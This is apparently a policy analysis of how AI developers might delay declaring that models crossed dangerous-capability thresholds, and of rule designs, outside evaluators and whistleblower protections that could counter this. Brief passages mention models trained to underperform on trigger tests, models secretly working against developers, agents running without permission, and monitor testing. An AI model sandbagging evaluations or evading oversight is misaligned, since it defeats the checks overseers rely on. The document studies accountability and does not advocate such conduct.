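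The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts grade the domains they know best, weighing the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages the grades. In the July edition, Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The evidence stops at 3 June, before the Hugging Face breach and the Astra designation.

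*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their flagship models. Stanford University (2025) reports that the topics include training data, risk mitigation and economic impact, and that the best of the 13 companies scored around 75 and the worst around 15. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from new criteria, since Stanford HAI notes that this was the first edition to revise the original indicators. The models assessed are also old by now. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 for OpenAI and Claude 4 for Anthropic.

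None of these projects measures designation avoidance, but a researcher can use the documents they collect to look for it.

### Measuring the lag

The most direct measure is the number of days between the first public evidence that a threshold may have been reached and the developer's declaration. The researcher has to define "evidence" and "declaration" beforehand, because these definitions can greatly change the measured delay.

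On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that its automated research threshold had been met. The lag before that declaration is 88 days if measured from the risk report of 14 August, and 5 days if measured from METR's assessment. It is 8 days if measured from 2 November, when Anthropic amended its share-sale filing of 26 October to add that it might imminently meet the threshold.

The end date is just as uncertain for GPT-5.3-Codex. When OpenAI released the model on 5 February 2026 with only a provisional finding, Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The lag was zero if that post counts as a declaration, and 183 days if OpenAI's looser wording of 7 August does. If only a formal finding counts, the lag had reached 303 days by 5 December and was still growing.

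Leaving out unfinished cases would make developers look much faster than they are. The two completed lags, 25 days for Astra and 88 for Anthropic's research threshold, average about 57 days. But the provisional findings on GPT-5.3-Codex, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Opus 4 had been open for at least 303, 506 and 562 days. Including them raises the median of the five to at least 303 days. Medical researchers do something similar for patients who are still alive when a study ends, recording how long each has survived so far.

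A lag can also include both testing and stalling, and the delayed report may show no dangerous capability. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing ones applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If she is right, the public waited a week for the card, which reported that the model had reached no Critical Capability Level.

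### Dating changes to the rules

A researcher can compare each version of a framework with the last, mark every change as stricter or looser, and count the days to the next model release. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risk categories the day before it released o3.

Companies that launch models often will have many of these suspicious-looking gaps by chance. If a company launches a model every 30 days, a change on a random date has about a 27% chance of falling within eight days of the next launch. With a launch every 120 days, the chance is about 7%. Companies may also review their rules before a launch for good reasons. A better test is to compare changes that loosen the rules with changes that tighten them. If both kinds tend to come shortly before launches, the launch schedule probably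 explains the timing, but if only the loosening changes do, avoidance becomes more likely.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) makes avoidance easier to detect by quoting twelve companies' frameworks side by side. As of December 2025, eight of the frameworks included conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's panel concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. The texts show that some changes were larger than others, since Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, whereas OpenAI added an exception for competitors and kept the duty to halt at Critical.

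Comparing versions of one document can miss a change made through another. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, which left the detailed commitments in its scaling policy without legal force. This did not require any change to the scaling policy's wording.

### Finding gaps by model and risk

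The Future of Life Institute also compares what each company reported about its flagship model. The table summarizes its findings for the five companies with safety frameworks.

| Risk | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta's Muse Spark | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower threshold uncertain, higher one not met | Treated as High | Below the alert threshold | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Test scores, no level |
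| Cyberattacks | Test scores, no threshold | Treated as High | Alert threshold reached, but not the critical level | Moderate | Test scores, no level |
| Automated AI research | Not met | Below High | Below the alert threshold | Moderate or lower, as part of loss of control | No information |
| Manipulation | Test scores, no threshold | No information | Below the alert threshold | No information | Tests of deception and flattery, no level |

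An empty cell is a warning sign only if the company had committed to reporting that result. OpenAI's framework does not track manipulation, which explains why that cell is empty. One of the institute's reviewers criticised xAI for "gaping holes", including the lack of data on AI research. But METR's comparison lists only malicious use and loss of control as the risks xAI's framework covers, so the missing data may reflect a narrow framework rather than a withheld result. The missing levels in Grok 4.1's model card are a stronger ground for complaint, because xAI's framework sets numerical thresholds and the card leaves readers to apply them.

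The same method can reveal tests that companies have stopped reporting. The institute found no human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, for any of the flagship models. Anthropic had run such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's cards had not mentioned a randomised one since GPT-5. These trials are among the few studies that could help settle whether a model gives novices meaningful help. If they become rarer while companies keep calling the question open, it becomes harder to believe that the companies are honestly uncertain. They still might be, since a well-resourced trial had already failed to give Anthropic a clear answer.

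### Coding hedged phrases

Phrases such as "cannot rule out" and "definitive evidence" are easy to search for. A researcher can code each official statement as below the threshold, open, or met. The table codes some statements from earlier sections, along with one for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Threshold | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | Open | Open | Open or met, depending on the passage |
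| Anthropic, lower weapons threshold | Open | Open | Open |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Below in November | Open | Met, on one reading |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | No statement coded | No statement coded | Open in August, met in September |

If companies hedged to avoid duties, their hedges should last longest where a firm finding would be most burdensome. The table shows nearly the opposite. OpenAI's Critical level carries the heaviest duties, and OpenAI took 25 days to replace its hedge with a finding. In biology, where both companies had already applied most of the safeguards, the findings stayed open for more than a year. Part of the reason may be that a model can demonstrate a cyberattack on a test machine, while nobody can safely let novices build a weapon. Companies also have little reason to spend money on settling a question when the answer wouldn't change what they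 do.

Two people should code the statements separately, because some are hard to classify. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, supports two different codes for biology. Companies also copy text from one card to the next, so ten cards with the same hedge may represent a single decision.

### Bunching just below a line

Accountants have a statistical test for a similar problem. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, found that unusually few US companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. Business conditions alone should produce small profits and small losses about equally often, so the pattern suggested that companies had adjusted their accounts. Burgstahler and Dichev estimated that 30–44% of companies with small losses had turned them into profits. Later researchers, including Durtschi and Easton,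 argued that the way the data were selected and scaled could produce much of the pattern without any manipulation.

McCrary (2008) developed a more general version, which estimates how common results are just above and just below a line and tests for a jump between them. He found a jump in votes within the US House of Representatives, where leaders can count supporters in advance and put off a vote they would narrowly lose, but not in elections to the House, where candidates can't control the exact vote.

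Suppose many AI developers publish scores on a dangerous-capability test with a threshold of 50, and the overall distribution predicts 40 results between 49 and 50 and another 40 between 50 and 51. A researcher instead finds 58 just below the threshold and 22 just above it. If each score in this range were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of at least 58 out of 80 falling below would be less than 1 in 10,000. About 18 of the 40 results expected just above the threshold seem to have moved below it. Developers might have tested less thoroughly, stopped training early or chosen a convenient scoring method.

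With five results, the same test has little power. The probability that all five would fall just below the line by chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But even if developers were shifting results as often as in the example, all five would fall below only about 20% of the time. A researcher would need around 30 results close to the line for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The few public designations also involve different thresholds, most of which are not numerical.

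Two results have come very close to a numerical threshold. One of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. xAI's framework, according to Gallagher, rules out releasing a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK, and Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. Gallagher calls the 49% an honesty rate, but the model narrowly passed only if the figure measures lies. Two near misses at different companies could easily be coincidence.

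A bunching test would also miss developers that release models whose scores exceed a threshold, since a company that can exempt a model has no need to keep its score down. A week after adopting its 50% rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

### Four cases compared

The table sets out what each explanation would lead a researcher to expect in four cases. Open lags run to 5 December 2026.

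| Case and lag | Avoidance predicts | Honest uncertainty predicts | How far the record separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons: open since 22 May 2025, at least 562 days | Few attempts to settle the question, and missing safeguards | Studies that could settle it, with safeguards in the meantime | Slightly, towards uncertainty. Anthropic added the safeguards and ran trials, at least until Opus 4.6. |
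| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity: open since 5 February 2026, at least 303 days | The developer reads its rules so that a burdensome duty falls away | The developer applies doubtful duties until it knows more | Moderately, towards avoiding one duty. OpenAI chose the lighter reading, but disclosed it. |
| Astra, Critical in cybersecurity: 7 August to 1 September 2026, 25 days | Silence, or a hedge with few costs, until safeguards are ready | An early warning, then tests, then a finding | Moderately, towards uncertainty. OpenAI gave a warning and paused some work early. |
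| Anthropic, automated research: 14 August to 10 November 2026, 88 days | A declaration once outsiders or the law make silence risky | A declaration once new data arrive | Hardly at all. Both happened within a few weeks. |

One or two unpublished dates could make some of these cases much clearer. For Astra, the most useful would be the dates when the model broke into the browser and the operating system. If this happened in the last days of August, OpenAI made its declaration almost as soon as it had strong evidence, but if it happened on 10 August, OpenAI waited three weeks, until the designation had become much less disruptive.

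A researcher studying Anthropic would want to know when staff first put their central estimate above two. Anthropic amended its original filing on 2 November, three days before METR published its assessment. But Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, so it presumably read a draft before publication and may already have known what METR would conclude. The order of the dates therefore doesn't show that the company acted independently.

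### Vague lines and private evidence

Nobody can say exactly when a model started to give novices "meaningful" help, so any lag measured from that point depends on how the researcher interprets "meaningful". Reporting the lag under two or three reasonable interpretations is more honest than choosing one.

The best evidence is often private. METR wrote that much of the material Anthropic redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Some reviews might never appear. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But if developers can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than those that evaluators write, and outsiders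 can't count the missing ones unless evaluators can disclose vetoes.

Published numbers can sometimes fill in part of the missing information. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for AI to double the company's rate of progress. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, speeding up labour speeds up the work only by the square root of that increase, so labour must become four to nine times as fast. Cotra put the current requirement at perhaps tenfold because faster research uses up the easiest discoveries sooner.

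Anthropic's staff had reported being about 12 times faster, which seemed too high to fit METR's estimate of a doubling. Cotra's calculation suggests the two figures are compatible. It rests on a simple model and an informal poll, so it is weak evidence by itself. But four days before the company made its determination, and without having seen the unredacted report, Cotra published the calculation along with her view that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

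### Hindsight and the penalty for openness

After a company makes a designation, its earlier documents seem full of signs that the designation was coming. In November, METR published its judgement that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July. A lag measured from that date would be 118 days, but outsiders could not have acted on the judgement in July.

Researchers can guard against hindsight by recording predictions when people make them and keeping the ones that fail. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted experts who thought OpenAI's research model had probably reached Critical, which OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied. A tracker that kept only the warnings developers later confirmed would make critics seem more accurate, and developers slower, than they are.

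The most serious bias comes from differences in how much companies publish. Suppose two developers each make ten mistakes, but one publishes enough for outsiders to find eight and the other only enough to find two. A list of known mistakes would make the more open company look four times as bad. A list of broken promises is similarly biased against companies that make precise promises, since nobody can show that a company has broken a vague one.

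The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew on Anthropic's disclosure, in its August risk report, that the filters had not covered these chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The lapse matters for the Claude Opus 4 case because the safeguards were less complete than outsiders could have known at the time. But critics learned of it because Anthropic reported it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful that the company had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose, but acknowledged that it might have left out the worst.

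The Future of Life Institute's index has the opposite bias, because it rewards disclosure and must rely on official reports being truthful. A tracker could reduce both biases by keeping separate counts of the problems a company disclosed and those outsiders uncovered, and by recording a missing document as missing instead of as a clean result.

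## Rules that take the declaration out of the developer's hands

A researcher with a good archive can show that a declaration came late, but only after the fact. A rule could limit the developer's choice in advance by specifying when it must decide, what happens if it doesn't, or who decides. Governments have tried such rules for other official findings that have burdensome consequences.

### Egypt in 2013

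US law cuts off most aid to a government after the military overthrows an elected leader. On 3 July 2013 Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi, who had won an election the year before. Calling this a coup would have stopped about $1.3 billion a year in military aid to an important ally. Later that month the Obama administration announced that the law did not require it to decide whether a coup had taken place, and that it would not decide. Nobody had a duty to make that decision, and the law set no deadline for it.

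In October the administration withheld fighter jets, helicopters and $260 million in cash, still without making a finding. This was much like an AI developer's precautionary treatment of a model.

Congress changed the rule for Egypt in January 2014. Aid could continue despite the events of 2013, but much of it required the secretary of state to certify that Egypt was taking steps towards democracy. If he said nothing, that money would now be held up, whereas previously it would have gone through. In April the secretary, John Kerry, told Congress that he could not yet certify this, and part of the aid was delayed. The next year's law let him waive the condition on national security grounds, and he did so in May 2015.

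### Ebola in 2014

The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts. A declaration puts pressure on governments to help, but it can also hurt the affected countries, because others may close borders and cancel flights.

The WHO reported Ebola in Guinea on 23 March 2014 and declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days later. By then, more than 900 people had died. According to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained, senior staff discussed a declaration in early June and worried that it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. An independent panel criticised the delay in 2015 and proposed an intermediate level of alert.

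Member states amended the rules in 2024, but added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", instead of the intermediate one. A fund that the WHO set up in 2015 probably did more good, because it pays for an early response without any declaration. When Ebola broke out in eastern Congo in August 2018, the WHO responded quickly but did not declare an emergency until July 2019, after its committee had advised against it three times.

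### Endangered species

Anyone can petition the US Fish and Wildlife Service to protect a species. If the petition has enough substance, the service must decide within twelve months of receiving it whether protection is warranted. The service can also answer "warranted but precluded" when more urgent species have to come first. The species then becomes a candidate and receives no protection under the Endangered Species Act. The service must review this answer every year, but can repeat it.

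By 2011 there were about 250 candidates. Two conservation groups had sued over missed deadlines, and in settlements that year the service agreed to propose or reject protection for each one by September 2016. By the end of 2016 about 30 candidates remained. The groups could go back to court if the service missed the new dates, whereas the yearly reviews had carried no such risk. The service could still give the third answer, however. It did so for the monarch butterfly in December 2020 and took four more years to propose protection. Some of this delay came from the service's limited budget for listing species, not from avoidance.

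### Five designs

These cases suggest five designs that a safety framework or a law could use, alone or together:

- Default safeguards: they apply unless the developer can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.
- A deadline: the developer must make a finding by a fixed date.
- An automatic trigger: a measured result brings the duties into force without anyone's decision.
- An outside decision: somebody other than the developer makes the finding.
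- Small steps: duties increase gradually, so that no single declaration is very expensive.

### Default safeguards

Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to the first design, because it allowed weaker safeguards only for models well below the threshold. If such a rule also sets a standard for ruling out a threshold, a developer gains nothing from weak or inconclusive tests, because such tests would not meet it. Without that standard, a developer could run an easy test badly and present the low score as proof that the model is well below the threshold.

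These rules can make developers pay for safeguards on harmless models. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $60 million and prevent 90% of the $1 billion harm expected from a model that has crossed the threshold, so they are worth having if the chance of a crossing is above 60/900, or about 7%. Suppose a developer also has eight small models, each with a 1% chance of having crossed. Safeguards on all eight would cost $480 million and prevent about $72 million of expected harm. A sensible rule would therefore include a cheap way to clear weak models, such as letting the developer show that they are far less capable than a model that outsiders have already tested thoroughly.

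Default safeguards also leave the question open, as happened with Claude Opus 4.

### Deadlines

OpenAI could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for its deep dives. If a finding were due 90 days after a developer first says it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI would have met the deadline for Astra with more than two months to spare. Its finding on ChatGPT Agent in biology would have been due in October 2025.

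Deadlines should run from an event the developer can't postpone, such as a test score above a level fixed in advance. They could also fall on set dates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside four companies might start running without permission. METR designed the exercise to recur periodically, whatever the companies release, so a company can't delay that kind of assessment by delaying a launch. A pause before internal use would also help, because a developer can get a lot of work out of a model before releasing it. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day interval before its researchers can use newly trained frontier models.

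A deadline can force a bad answer. Trials with human volunteers take months, and a developer that runs out of time may simply find that the model is below the threshold. If the rule allows "undetermined", as the signed answer proposed earlier does, developers could use that answer to put off a declaration, as agencies have used "warranted but precluded" to put off decisions. Combining the two designs would address this, because the full duties would apply for as long as the answer is "undetermined".

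### Automatic triggers

Some triggers are already automatic. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing power, and the developer can escape that presumption only by arguing for an exemption. Computing power is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of what a model can do. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) notes that compute thresholds are common in policy but have significant limitations.

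Google's alert thresholds are more directly tied to the danger. When Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, Google disclosed that later versions might reach the Critical Capability Level within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. But Google designs the test and can change the threshold. Newman and colleagues call it "chilling" that the company alone decides where the threshold lies, whether a model has crossed it and what to do next.

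A trigger that leaves no room for judgement gives the developer a strong reason to influence the score. Suppose the trigger is 50 points and random error has a standard deviation of 5 points. A model whose true score is 55 will score below 50 in about 16% of runs. If the developer runs the test four times and reports the lowest result, the reported score will be below 50 about half the time. The developer could also stop training early, or train the model to do badly on that test. A rule could make all this harder by counting every run and letting outsiders keep the questions secret.

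Fixed triggers produce false alarms as well. In the same example, a model with a true score of 45 sets off the trigger in 16% of single runs. Tests also become too easy, as some of OpenAI's biology tests may have been for Astra, but their scores would still be conclusive under an automatic rule.

### Small steps

Splitting the duties into steps does not help by itself. In the first worked example, declaring costs the developer $80 million net of its private benefit, and the safeguards spare it $20 million of expected harm if the model has crossed the threshold. With four equal steps, each step costs the developer $20 million and spares it $5 million, so the developer still takes none of them.

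Steps work when the early ones are cheap relative to the protection they give. A first step that costs $8 million and prevents half the harm saves the developer $10 million if there is a crossing, so a developer that puts the probability of a crossing above 0.8 will take that step. It will stop there, because the remaining steps cost $72 million and save it only another $10 million.

Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 fits this reasoning because it came after the company had lightened the duties, but one case under heavy scrutiny is weak evidence. More levels also mean more thresholds to argue about and more declarations about fairly harmless models, and people may learn to ignore those declarations. Lighter duties at each level could also protect the public less than a single level with demanding duties, even if a developer sometimes avoids declaring it.

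### An outside decision

Food and drug regulators do not let manufacturers be the only judges of whether their products are safe. Newman and colleagues want AI thresholds treated the same way, with governments, academics and civil society helping to set and oversee them. They cite a survey in which experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best measures against systemic risks from AI. Some of the experts added that the thresholds' effect may depend on legitimate third parties setting them.

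The WHO's experience shows that an outside body can also delay a declaration. Flight bans would not have hurt the WHO itself, but it depended on the goodwill of the governments that a declaration would have offended. AI evaluators similarly depend on developers for access to their models.

METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an "audit". It had tested the models under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

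METR, an outside evaluator, gained considerably more access to Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that this had begun with METR. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

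Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Its terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026).

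| Arrangement | What the company can remove or block | What the evaluator can still tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies, early 2026 | Any non-public information about itself; it could also withdraw without anyone knowing | Its overall conclusions, which needed no company's approval |
| METR's review of Anthropic's section on misaligned AI, October 2026 | Any part of the review, or all of it | Whether Anthropic made redactions, if it allowed publication |
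| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace, November 2026 | Any non-public information | That there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture; no veto | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions limit its conclusions |
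| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December 2026 | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

METR began its research-pace assessment before Anthropic announced the narrower redaction terms. The new terms are the best in the table for catching designation avoidance, although redactions to protect architecture and similar secrets could still hide some of the evidence on how fast Anthropic is progressing.

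### What evaluators at OpenAI cannot do

OpenAI's terms are much tighter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that nobody can access OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

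Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, has since complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", EconoTimes reported on 4 December.

Two limits matter most for designations. First, Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was used only internally, so under these terms a finding about a similar model would stay private. But Transluce will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside the company's management would know about it.

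Second, none of the four assignments, as OpenAI describes them, is to judge whether a model has reached High or Critical capability. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and probably test its monitors. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. These are useful projects, but an evaluator could complete any of them without learning whether OpenAI was delaying a designation.

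### Whether the evaluators are independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time, and some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges adds that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

METR's account supports part of this. It is funded by donations, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In its report on the four companies, METR acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Readers also cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then left.

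Still, METR provides some check on developers. It published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the company's research threshold, which contradicted Anthropic's public finding, and Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later. An evaluator that developers can dismiss may be able to do this once or twice. Its position would be stronger if a law required every large developer to admit some qualified evaluator, because a company could then no longer end outside scrutiny by dismissing one evaluator.

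Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape control. Even a fully independent body that had to rule on thresholds now would therefore often be replacing the developer's judgement with its own. That would remove the conflict of interest but not the uncertainty. A cautious official might also designate too readily, because officials would be blamed for disasters but get no credit for useful products.

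### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, mostly under voluntary agreements. Neither is a regulator, and neither appears to have the power to designate a model or to publish results on an unreleased model against its developer's wishes. The US center published a detailed evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, but anyone can download those models. The public learned from OpenAI that both bodies had tested GPT-5.3-Codex.

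The European Commission has more authority. It can demand access to a model, and it can classify a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. This classification is a designation by an outsider, but it determines whether the AI Act's heavier duties apply, not whether the model has crossed a threshold in its developer's framework. Officials must also protect trade secrets, which limits what they can publish.

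Governments could get more information from developers without making it public. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers give officials details of current and planned training runs, and share evidence of dangerous capabilities with independent experts and with other developers that also report. A developer would then have less reason to fear that reporting would help rivals that disclose nothing. The proposal depends on agencies being able to understand the information and keep it secret.

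### Staff who disagree with a finding

The people who ran the tests are the most likely to know that a company is avoiding a designation. By early October 2026, OpenAI had fired three employees who say it punished them for being outspoken about safety. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports the company's claim that they mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports their warning that other safety staff will now be afraid to raise concerns. The public evidence does not settle who is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) draws the narrower conclusion that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

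California's SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An employee who thinks executives are withholding a designation could use it, particularly if the company's public statements are misleading.

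The protection does not cover someone who goes to a journalist, and an employee worried about a questionable judgement close to a threshold may struggle to show a specific danger. Evaluators who work inside a company but for another organisation are probably not covered. Employees also cannot rely on these evaluators to make a concern public. Apollo, for example, cannot publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

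A regulator could reduce the need for whistleblowers by requiring developers to submit the testers' written objections along with each finding. Employees who disagreed with a finding would then be following a procedure rather than defying the company. Managers might respond by choosing testers who rarely object, so the regulator would also need the right to interview staff without the company's approval.
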